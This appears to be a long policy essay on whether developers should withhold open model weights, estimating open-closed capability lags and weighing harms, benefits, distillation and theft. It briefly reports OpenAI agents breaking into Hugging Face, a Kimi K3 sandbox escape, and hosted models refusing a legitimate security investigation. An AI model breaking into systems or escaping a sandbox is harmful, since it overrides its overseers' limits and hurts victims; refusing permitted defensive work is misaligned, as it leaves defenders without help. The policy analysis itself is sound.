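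Familiarity can also distort hacking tests. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the company examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the alteration by comparison, but this would not help it find an unknown flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular has observed the same behaviour in closed models, so it inflates scores for both open and closed models, and nobody knows by how much for each.

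The time a developer keeps a model private before release adds to the delay. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. A lag measured from public release leaves out the months when only the developer had the capability. The developer benefits from those months if it uses them for testing, although competitors are usually training their next models at the same time.

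Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI found it narrowing for hacking, while Epoch's average for general ability rose slightly. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and argue that the time open models take to match an era's first leading closed model halves with each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. In the current era, of models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Only the first figure is close to half of 8.5, so the halving depends on which closed model is counted as the era's first. Three eras are also very few data points for a trend.

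### From a matching score to a usable substitute

Premise 4 concerns particular people who might do harm, and some of them have to wait longer than a benchmark lag suggests, because that lag describes the best models in the world. Someone who relies on a home computer has to wait for a model small enough to run on it, though a group that can rent a server avoids this extra delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the organisation's studies, includes an August 2025 finding that models for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

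A score is also a weak guide to how well a model works in practice. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still use Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. An attacker who needs a model to work for hours without supervision may have the same preference. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a model that completes one might fail against a well-run company.

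Other differences favour the attacker. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open models, so its scores probably understate their abilities slightly. Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, a criminal could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would help a great deal with a step that the model manages occasionally, though not with one it can never manage.

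An attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job, and that model may be well below the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before users received the update. Because a model that can do this is already public, a developer that withholds a stronger one can't count this kind of attack among the harms that waiting avoids, though it may prevent others.

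A model's lag in general ability is a poor guide to its lag in a particular dangerous ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general ability when Moonshot published it, but much further behind in hacking. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2 per cent overall in the British and American government assessment, against an average of 76.2 for leading US models. A developer estimating r should therefore use the lag in the ability it is worried about.

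### Why biology may be different

None of the lags in the table is for biology. AISI says that its hacking results can't be used to infer other abilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and scored whether it answered and in how much detail. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so its results don't show how capable the model was.

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss give one rough lower bound on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In biology, neither gpt-oss nor the other open-weight models matched o3, a closed model available since April 2025. Open-weight models were therefore at least 111 days behind on those tests when OpenAI released gpt-oss in August. The true lag could have been much longer, and the tests are now more than a year old.

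There are reasons to expect a longer lag in biology than in hacking. A computer can check at once whether an attack on a program has worked, so a developer can let a model practise hacking thousands of times and reward each success, much as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Checking whether a laboratory procedure works takes materials, equipment and days of work. If all the leading publishers of open weights also filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, the lag could become very long.

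Factual knowledge may spread faster. A developer that trains a large model on scientific papers teaches it a lot of biology without trying to. In CAISI's tests on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and the closed Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. Scores that high make it hard to tell models apart, but the lag in textbook knowledge seems close to zero. Making a pathogen takes much more than answering multiple-choice questions, though, and nobody has published a measured lag for the practical help that would make a model dangerous.

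The steps between knowledge and harm also matter more in biology. A person with perfect instructions still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. If these are the main obstacles, withholding the model changes little, and so does the release of a substitute. If the model's advice makes up for missing skill, the lag to estimate is the time until a public substitute can give comparable advice, and that lag is the hardest to measure safely.

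### Distillation, theft and other companies' choices

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still shorten the lag by offering hosted access, because competitors can distil the model by sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused Moonshot of doing this to American models on a large scale while building Kimi K3, and that Moonshot had not responded. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team of similar campaigns against Claude. These are allegations, some from a competitor that wants tighter rules, and several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

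If the allegations are broadly right, hosted access raises m by letting the developer learn from real use, but it also raises k by giving imitators material. Suppose it cuts the average time to learn from six months to three and the average time to replicate from seven months to four. The chance of learning first then rises only from 54 to 57 per cent. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. Such measures matter to premise 4 because they could let a developer learn faster without also speeding up imitation.

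Someone who steals the weights gets the capability immediately. If the thief publishes them, as someone did with LLaMA, the option ends for everybody. The risk of a public leak raises r proportionally more when the option would otherwise have lasted longer. A 2 per cent monthly chance of a leak cuts a mean lag of four months only to 3.7, but cuts a mean lag of two years to about sixteen months. Measured lags would not reflect a theft by someone who keeps the weights, such as a foreign intelligence service. Withholding the model could still protect the public from everyone else, but not from that government.

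Past lags also depended on a few companies, most of them Chinese, choosing to publish strong models soon after training them. Those companies can change course, as Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's December policy suggest. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It argues that tighter American controls on rented chips, together with defences against distillation, could stretch the lag of Chinese models to nine months. It also repeats a Reuters report that Z.ai has already delayed releases for lack of chips. The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the frontier does not yet support the nine-month forecast.

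One company's restraint lowers r only a little if the others carry on. Suppose each of five developers could publish a substitute, at a rate of 0.05 per month. The mean lag is then four months. If one developer stops publishing, the mean rises to five months, and if four stop, it rises to twenty. A developer can't estimate r from its own intentions or from the average of past lags alone, because r depends mostly on the least cautious company that is close enough to catch up.

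## The objection that withholding buys only months

Withholding weights can seem pointless if another company will publish a comparable model in four to seven months, the range AISI measured for hacking. Criminals will soon have the capability whatever the developer does, and until then withholding only keeps it from honest users.

The computer security expert Bruce Schneier took this view in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). He assumed that rival closed models were a few months behind Anthropic's best and open ones less than a year. "At best, any ban only serves to delay the problem for a short while," he wrote. He added that a capability can spread without anyone training a better model, because much of what a model can do depends on its *harness*, the ordinary software that connects it to users and to tools such as web search. After Anthropic announced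 Claude Mythos in April, programmers rushed to build harnesses that would get similar results from other models, and a company in Prague used a much smaller model to reproduce the few hacking results that outsiders could check. If Schneier is right, comparing only the models overstates how long a capability stays private.

Other critics say the delay hurts the wrong people. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio. He argued that restrictions leave foreign attackers with a model they can modify as they like, while American defenders lose the tools they need to counter it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that keeping models from bad actors may use up money and political attention that could go to repairing vulnerable systems.

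Some later evidence supports the objection. In November the evaluation company Vals had models try to break into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved customers met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and that a DeepSeek model with public weights met 73 per cent, at $2 to $3 an attempt compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where a model had to get into one company's network to reach another's. There the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Irregular's October test of GLM-5.3 is less alarming. Pogorelec reports that the model completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks, though this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

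### June 2026

The events of one week in June made the objection popular. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the company received an order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

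Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, according to the AI researcher Simon Willison, and published the weights on 16 June. The United States seemed to have banned a capability in the same week that a Chinese company gave it away. The Wall Street Journal ran a headline saying that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. In May, Dario Amodei had estimated that defenders had six to 12 months before abilities like Mythos's became widely available, but Sivesind wrote that this had happened within six weeks.

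GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Sivesind's main figure came from a comparison by the security company Semgrep that did not include Mythos and tested for only one type of flaw. That flaw lets a user see someone else's records on a website by changing an identifier in the request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39 per cent, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, scored 32 to 37. The blogger thezvi explained in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense* that many models can find a flaw if someone points them at the right piece of code, but Mythos could search large amounts of code unaided and join several flaws into a working attack.

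Z.ai came much closer in late August with GLM-5.3, which nearly equalled Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. That was less than four months after Amodei's warning, so on this one test even the lower end of his estimate was too long. The delay lasted only months, as the objectors had said it would, but it had not already ended in June, as some people claimed then.

The June order also differs from a decision to withhold weights because it ended hosted access to Fable and Mythos, whose weights had never been public. Defenders lost the most. Anthropic had let about 200 vetted organisations use Mythos to look for software flaws, and by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to about 100 American organisations, but Fable was still offline on 1 July. A developer that withholds weights but keeps its hosted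 service running does much less harm to defenders.

Saif Khan, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, criticised the ban on Fable, and Sivesind lists him among those who think restrictions on American models don't slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But thezvi quotes Khan also urging the United States to use Mythos to strengthen its defences while it can. That advice makes sense only if a head start of a few months is useful.

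### Why the length of the lag cancels out

Suppose that once a model's weights are public, people do harm worth H with it every month and good worth B. A substitute with the same effects will appear after T months whatever the developer does. Publishing today therefore gives the world T extra months of both the harm and the good, and

gain from withholding = T × H - T × B = T(H - B)

Suppose release would cause H units of harm and B units of benefit in each month of the lag. If H is 3 and B is 2, withholding gains 4 over a four-month lag and 12 over a twelve-month lag. If H is 2 and B is 3, it loses the same amounts. The length of the lag changes how much is at stake, but whether withholding is better depends only on whether H exceeds B.

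A short lag is therefore not in itself a reason to publish. Withholding may prevent only four months of fraud, but it also deprives honest users of the model for only four months, because afterwards they can use the substitute too. People who make the objection often treat the harm as postponed and the benefit as lost for good. People who favour caution can make the opposite mistake, by assuming that withholding prevents every fraud the model would ever have enabled.

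The cancellation still holds if the date of the substitute is uncertain, with T as the average lag. It also holds if later effects count for less than earlier ones. With a discount rate of ρ, (1 - e^(-ρT))/ρ replaces T, and since that is positive for any lag, the better choice still depends on H and B.

A large one-off loss doesn't change the result if the substitute would cause the same loss. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares publication with hosted access in a case where a hostile state already has an equivalent model, so the state can do the same things under either policy. Publication is better if its yearly net benefit to everyone else is greater than the discount rate ρ times the one-off loss from being unable to recall the weights. With Commey's illustrative figures of 0.35 for ρ and 0.38 for the loss, the yearly benefit has to exceed 0.133.

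Commey assumes that a developer who keeps the weights private avoids the one-off loss permanently. If a substitute causes the same loss T years later, withholding only delays the loss, but it also forgoes only T years of net benefit. The gain from withholding and the benefit forgone are both multiplied by 1 - e^(-ρT), so the threshold is 0.133 whether the lag is four months or four years.

The length of the lag starts to matter when withholding has a fixed cost, one that doesn't grow with time. Suppose that cost is 5, perhaps because a government has to set up a licensing office or customers have to rebuild products based on the model. With H at 3 and B at 2, withholding is then worth T - 5, a loss of 1 if the lag is four months and a gain of 2 if it is seven. The June order had such a cost, since businesses that had built Mythos into their work lost it without warning. Anyone who objects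 that withholding buys only months should therefore be able to name a fixed cost that those months are too few to repay.

Harm may also come in bursts instead of at a constant monthly rate. Attackers gain most while users wait for a published fix, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Lee (2026) calls this period the patch gap in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. More generally, a new capability does the most damage while defenders are unprepared. Suppose publication today causes an initial burst of damage of 20, and four months of preparation would reduce it to 8. Even if H is only 2 and B is 3, a four-month delay then loses 4 on the monthly flows but avoids 12 of the burst damage. If nobody uses the time to prepare, the delay only loses 4. Schneier accepted that a delay could be useful if the world used it to decide what to do, but thought no existing institution could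 organise this.

The lag also stops cancelling out if the developer can learn something while withholding the model. Suppose a model has a 0.7 chance of being benign, with a net benefit of 3 a month, and a 0.3 chance of being dangerous, with a net harm of 7 a month. Its expected effect is zero, so without more information publishing and withholding are equally good, however long the lag before a substitute appears. If a test shows after one month whether the model is benign, the developer can publish it only if it is, and expects to gain 2.1 for each month left before the substitute appears. The expected gain is 6.3 for a lag of four months, 12.6 for seven months, and zero for one month. A short lag is therefore a much stronger objection to waiting for test results than to delaying a model already known to do more harm than good.

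### Leaders and followers

T also depends on which developer is deciding. Suppose only one company has a capability, and five others could each publish a substitute at the rate used earlier. If the leader withholds, the public waits four months on average, or five if one of the other companies also decides not to publish. T is therefore four months for the leader and one month for that follower. With H at 3 and B at 2, the leader's restraint is worth 4 and the follower's is worth 1.

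A follower can have even less influence than that. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was already behind a public model when it came out, so its release did not make any general ability public sooner. "Someone else will publish it anyway" is therefore a good argument for a company in Amazon's position, but a leader that withholds its model can still delay public access until someone else publishes a comparable one.

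But followers set the lag together. Each of the five may expect the others to publish soon, and each will be right because they all expect it. If four of them held back, the average wait would be 20 months. A follower that expects to earn 3 from publishing has no selfish reason to give that up to save the world 1, so restraint by all of them probably requires an agreement or a law. This is why Schneier thinks only collective action would solve the problem, and why he is so pessimistic about it.

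Public statements from Chinese companies suggest that he is right about their intentions. Sivesind quotes Zhou Hongyi, the head of 360 Security Technology, saying that a tool this important "can't remain solely in American hands". Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, expected his company to have an open model to rival Fable before the end of the year. Moonshot, another Chinese company, reached that level first on the general index that Raschka uses, with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

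Publishing weights can also speed up other developers, because it gives all of them a better starting point, much as GLM-5.2 gave Z.ai one for GLM-5.3. A leader that publishes may therefore bring forward later open models as well as this one, in which case T understates the effect of its decision.

Even a leading developer that withholds its weights can help followers by showing that something is possible. Schneier thinks the demonstration of Mythos prompted programmers to work on better harnesses. A developer that wants to delay its followers therefore has a reason to say little about what its model can do, but defenders can't prepare for an ability they haven't heard of.

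### Who is delayed

The formula T(H - B) treats the public as one group that obtains a capability on one date. Varadarajan objects that attackers obtain substitutes before defenders do, and Commey works out when this would be true and how much it would matter.

In his model, the developer restricts access, and both sophisticated adversaries (such as state hackers) and defenders (such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software) look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, wait for a foreign release or develop something themselves. Each group succeeds at a constant rate per year, λ_S for the adversaries and λ_D for the defenders, so their average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years.

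A group that obtains the capability at time T has it from then on. With a discount rate of ρ, that access amounts to

∫ e^(-ρt) dt from T to infinity = e^(-ρT)/ρ

For a waiting time with constant rate λ, the average of e^(-ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). A group's expected access, in discounted years, is therefore

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

The fraction λ/(λ + ρ) equals 1 - ρ/(λ + ρ), so it rises with λ. The adversaries' A is therefore larger than the defenders' exactly when λ_S is larger than λ_D. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

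In Commey's baseline, adversaries gain access at a rate λ_S of 0.95 per year and defenders at a rate λ_D of 0.70, with a discount rate ρ of 0.35. Adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. Their expected access is 2.09 and 1.90 discounted years respectively, so the adversaries are ahead by 0.18 years, or about two months. In another of his examples, defenders gain access much faster than adversaries, with λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5. With the same ρ, adversaries get 1.04 discounted years of access and defenders 2.32, so restriction helps the defenders by 1.28 years.

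An advantage for the adversaries doesn't show that the developer should publish. If it published on the first day, each group would have 1/ρ, or 2.86, discounted years of access. In the baseline, restriction therefore takes 0.77 of those years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. Counting only these two groups, restriction is still worthwhile if a year of access lets adversaries do more than about 1.24 times as much damage as it lets defenders prevent. Commey gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, yet publication still adds more to the adversaries' expected capability after a year than to the defenders', because the model is five times as useful to adversaries.

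The rates are guesses. Commey says nobody has measured them, and that the gap between release dates, which AISI measured, is a different quantity. Even so, adversaries will usually be ahead if defenders have no route of their own. An open-weight release by a rival company reaches hospitals and state hackers on the same day, though hackers may be quicker to use it, and adversaries can also gain access in other ways, such as theft and bulk distillation. The developer can provide a route for defenders by giving approved ones hosted access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Those defenders hardly have to wait, provided the safeguards let them do their work. The safeguards got in the way in July, when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Varadarajan's complaint is therefore much stronger against the June order, which closed the defenders' own route, than against a developer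 that withholds its weights but keeps that route open.

Commey's third group is *opportunistic* misusers, people who would try fraud or hacking if a tool were free and easy but will not steal or distil a model to get one. While access is restricted, the rate λ at which they find substitutes is close to zero, so withholding delays them longest. Publication raises a group's expected capability at time t by the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by e^(-λt), the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. In Commey's baseline, that chance one year after release is 39 per cent for adversaries and 50 per cent for defenders. For opportunists it is close to 100 per cent, so they gain nearly all of the model's usefulness to them.

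Refusals can stop opportunists, even though skilled users can get past them. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, so its unskilled users don't need to know how to remove refusals.

Unskilled attackers may fail to do much with a model. In June, Axios reported that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had found in use were poor, and quoted one researcher who thought criminals' skill had not caught up with their desire to use AI. Better models may remove this obstacle. Schneier's main observation about Fable was that users needed much less expertise and less detailed instructions to get it to do difficult things than they did with earlier models. An open-weight model that required as little of its users would help opportunists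 more than its benchmark scores suggest.

Opportunists are the main reason Commey does not treat his result as a case for publication. In his illustrative figures, hosted access cuts opportunistic misuse to 4 per cent of what unprotected weights would allow, and in his wider comparison of four release policies, each is best for some values of the inputs. His assumption also leaves out substitutes that opportunists don't have to look for. Like everyone else, they wait for another company to publish a convenient model, so one developer's restraint can at most delay them until that happens.

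### Whether early harm will bring a response in time

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the closed frontier about six months ahead of the best open-weight model and expects it to stay there. He thinks this lag makes open weights easier to tolerate, because if closed models are under control by the time open ones become dangerous, the closed models' developers will have six months to warn people and prepare.

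He also argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, after a first small one. Campaigners should therefore press for action in advance only when waiting for that "first foreshock" would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not of criminals who use open-weight models. If hackers do billions of dollars of damage, he expects governments to ban open weights long before the internet collapses.

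Alexander finds biological terrorism more frightening, but notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. An anthrax campaign that would have killed one person will then kill two, and governments will panic.

He concedes in brackets that attempts at bioterrorism are rare and AI is improving fast, so there may be no attempt between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The chance of this depends on how often terrorists make attempts and how fast effectiveness doubles. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes almost nine doublings, or about 36 months if effectiveness doubles every four months. If terrorists make an attempt once every two years on average, the chance of no attempt in those 36 months is 22 per cent. If effectiveness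 doubles every month, the interval is only nine months and the chance rises to 69 per cent.

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention. If AI doubled the number of attempts, the two chances of getting no warning would fall from 22 and 69 per cent to 5 and 47 per cent. But a foreshock is a warning about AI only if someone recognises AI's part in it. When a person runs a model on his own computer, no developer has a record of what he asked, and an anthrax letter that kills two people looks much like one that kills one. If investigators noticed AI's contribution half the time, the chances would return to 22 and 69 per cent. A wave of hacking might produce a warning sooner, but the response might deal only with hacking.

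The theory also assumes that the response will work. A ban can stop future releases, but every model already published stays in circulation, including the one used in the first attack and any that companies publish before the ban takes effect. If the effectiveness of open models doubles every four months and a ban takes a year, attacks that were twice as deadly at the foreshock could be 16 times as deadly by the time releases stop. The Commerce Department acted against Fable within three days, before anybody had shown serious harm, and its order worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. The same order against GLM-5.2 would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

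Governments have prepared a little in advance, which counts slightly against Alexander's view of politics. On 2 June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days with their strongest models before release. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that passes reports of flaws found with AI's help to government and infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement contained no results on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

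Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights, and his argument is about whether campaigners should use their influence to seek a ban. A developer can keep its own weights private without using any of that influence. His six months of warning also exist only because frontier companies withhold their weights. If OpenAI or Anthropic published its best model on the day it finished testing, open-weight models would not lag behind, and nobody outside the company would have time to prepare.

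## What withholding costs and what it can make irreversible

While a developer delays release to test and prepare, honest users go without the weights. Premise 5 of the argument for waiting compares the value of that testing and preparation with the benefit users forgo, which the worked example assumed to be 10. Premise 2, that a developer can undo withholding by publishing later, is true of the files, but publishing them may not restore everything people lost in the meantime.

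### What people go without

Withholding a model's weights forgoes only the benefits that people can't already get from hosted models or older open-weight ones, so those benefits, like the risks of release, have to be measured at the margin.

Lower prices are the easiest benefit to measure. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) reports Mozilla's estimate that the price of the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's ability has fallen from about $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens in three years. The estimate uses advertised prices and doesn't cover every kind of use. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla credits much of the fall to Meta's Llama 3.1 and to DeepSeek, which forced competitors to cut their prices in 2024. The price gap between open and closed models is still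 wide. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn review, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, although GLM-5.2 did better on a test of designing web pages.

At those prices, a firm that buys a billion output tokens a month pays $4,400 for GLM-5.2 and $50,000 for Fable 5, a difference of $45,600. Because GLM-5.2 is already public, the firm can save money on any work that model can do, even if a developer withholds a better one. Suppose GLM-5.2 can do four-fifths of the firm's work, and the new model could do the rest at the same low price. Withholding the new model then costs the firm $9,120 a month, the extra it pays to use Fable 5 for the remaining fifth.

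Private and local use is harder to quantify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. In Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation gives the example of a dissident who plans a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a hosted model, the provider has a record of her questions, which her government can request.

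Most of these people don't need a model that anyone proposes to withhold. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for 1 per cent. Downloads understate the use of large models, because a hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Business Standard reports that in June 2026 the five models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, all had public weights. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are too weak to run the assistants activists need. Activists would gain from stronger models, but probably only after someone had distilled a frontier release into something a laptop could run.

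The loss to research is the hardest to estimate. Outsiders need the weights to study how a model works inside and to check its developer's claims without asking permission, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3's safeguards. But much research doesn't need the newest model. The experiments on filtered training data, for example, used much smaller ones. Withholding mainly delays research on questions that arise only with the strongest models, such as whether any safeguard survives fine-tuning in a model that can build its own attacks.

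When users adopt a model slowly, delaying its release loses more benefit than it appears to. Mozilla found that 79 per cent of developers use open models but only 51 per cent have put them into production. Suppose a model yields 1 unit of benefit a month for its first six months, while users are setting it up, and 3 units a month after that, until a better model replaces it 18 months from now. Publishing today yields 42 units, while publishing in six months yields 24. The delay loses 18 units, three times what the first six months would have brought, because users still have to set the model up and lose six months of full use at the end.

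### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented case of defensive work with open weights is Hugging Face's response to the attack by OpenAI's agents from 9 to 13 July 2026. The company had to work out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its actions were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log held more than 17,000 events. Analysing the log with a model meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. When the team sent these to commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

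The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. This would have helped even if the hosted models had refused nothing, because using them would have meant sending them the credentials.

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 only 27 days before the attack ended, so if it had delayed the weights by a month for testing, Hugging Face would probably have had to do without them. It's unclear how much Hugging Face would have lost, because it didn't report whether an older open-weight model could have done the job.

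The case is weaker evidence against withholding than some people claimed. The immediate obstacle was the filters on hosted models, which a provider can change without releasing model weights. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face a place in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme (OpenAI, 2026). Earlier access might have prevented the refusals, though Hugging Face would still have had to send its data elsewhere. Hugging Face also has engineers and servers that a small hospital lacks.

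The case also doesn't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. The attacking models were closed models that OpenAI was testing with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. Nobody counted how many criminals used GLM-5.2 that month, and it would have read malicious code for them just as readily.

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as concluding that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open source was the fastest way to give every defender the attackers' capabilities. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but its own account was more modest. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders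 to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. A defender can follow that advice with a model that is already public, without getting every new model on the day its developer finishes it.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, technology companies published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by early August, including OpenAI, which joined late. In the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies made four main arguments:

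- Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- Competition spreads beyond the model developers to cloud services, chips and applications, which lowers prices.
- Customers keep control of their data and don't become locked into one provider.
- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and many researchers can find and repair weaknesses that a closed company might miss.

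They added that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are published, but thought prohibition was the wrong response.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic the following Monday. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite "at least as likely". He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines.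 He wanted mandatory testing of both open and closed models before release to settle such questions.

Amodei was answering a stronger claim than the companies had made. They wrote that safety "may depend on" giving more people the ability to test models, and that open models broaden defence. Both could be true even if open models helped attackers more than defenders. But security counts in favour of openness overall only if open models help defenders more. That is at least plausible for software flaws, since many people can look for the same flaw and repair it. The letter does not mention biology, where that reasoning is weakest.

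Both texts were mainly about bans. Most of the benefits the companies listed would still be there after a six-month wait, so they are a weak argument against a delay of that length. The companies' warning that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas is more relevant to a delay, because a developer might lose its users while it waits.

### Irreversible harm on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein met the same difficulty in environmental law. The *precautionary principle*, in its strong form, calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk of significant harm, even if the evidence is uncertain. Sunstein (2003) rejected it, arguing that it "leads in no direction at all". Every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. He thought it seemed to offer guidance because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly through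 loss aversion. Someone who thinks only about criminals using published weights will therefore conclude that precaution requires withholding them, while someone who thinks only about a few companies controlling a powerful technology will conclude that it requires release.

Sunstein's 2006 paper *Irreversible and Catastrophic* proposed a narrower rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should give up some benefits now to keep the option of preventing it later. For model weights, those are the benefits of release. He cautioned that sometimes every choice risks irreversible harm, so avoiding one such harm may cause another. A separate principle for potential catastrophes allows special precautions against worst cases, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic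 losses. This second principle fits a model that might help start a pandemic much better than one that might help with fraud.

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, also points out that the word "irreversible" can cover too much, since any loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes two more useful meanings. An action can be irreversible because it removes flexibility that would have been valuable later, or a loss can be irreversible because the thing lost was unique and irreplaceable.

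### Which losses are irreversible

Money is neither unique nor a form of flexibility in Sunstein's sense. A firm that pays an extra $9,120 a month won't get that money back when the weights are released, but this is an ordinary loss, as is a six-month delay to most research. Both belong in the forgone benefit, so also counting them as irreversible harm would be double-counting.

Some losses from withholding are as final as any harm from release. If the police arrest an activist because of what she typed into a hosted model, releasing the weights later doesn't help her. Nor does it help patients hurt by a cyberattack that their hospital could have stopped with a better model. Hosted access for approved defenders can prevent much of the harm to patients, but it doesn't protect the activist, because the provider still keeps records. Since people can suffer irreversible harm under either policy,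 a developer has to compare how likely and how large the harms are, and can't choose withholding just because it can release the weights later.

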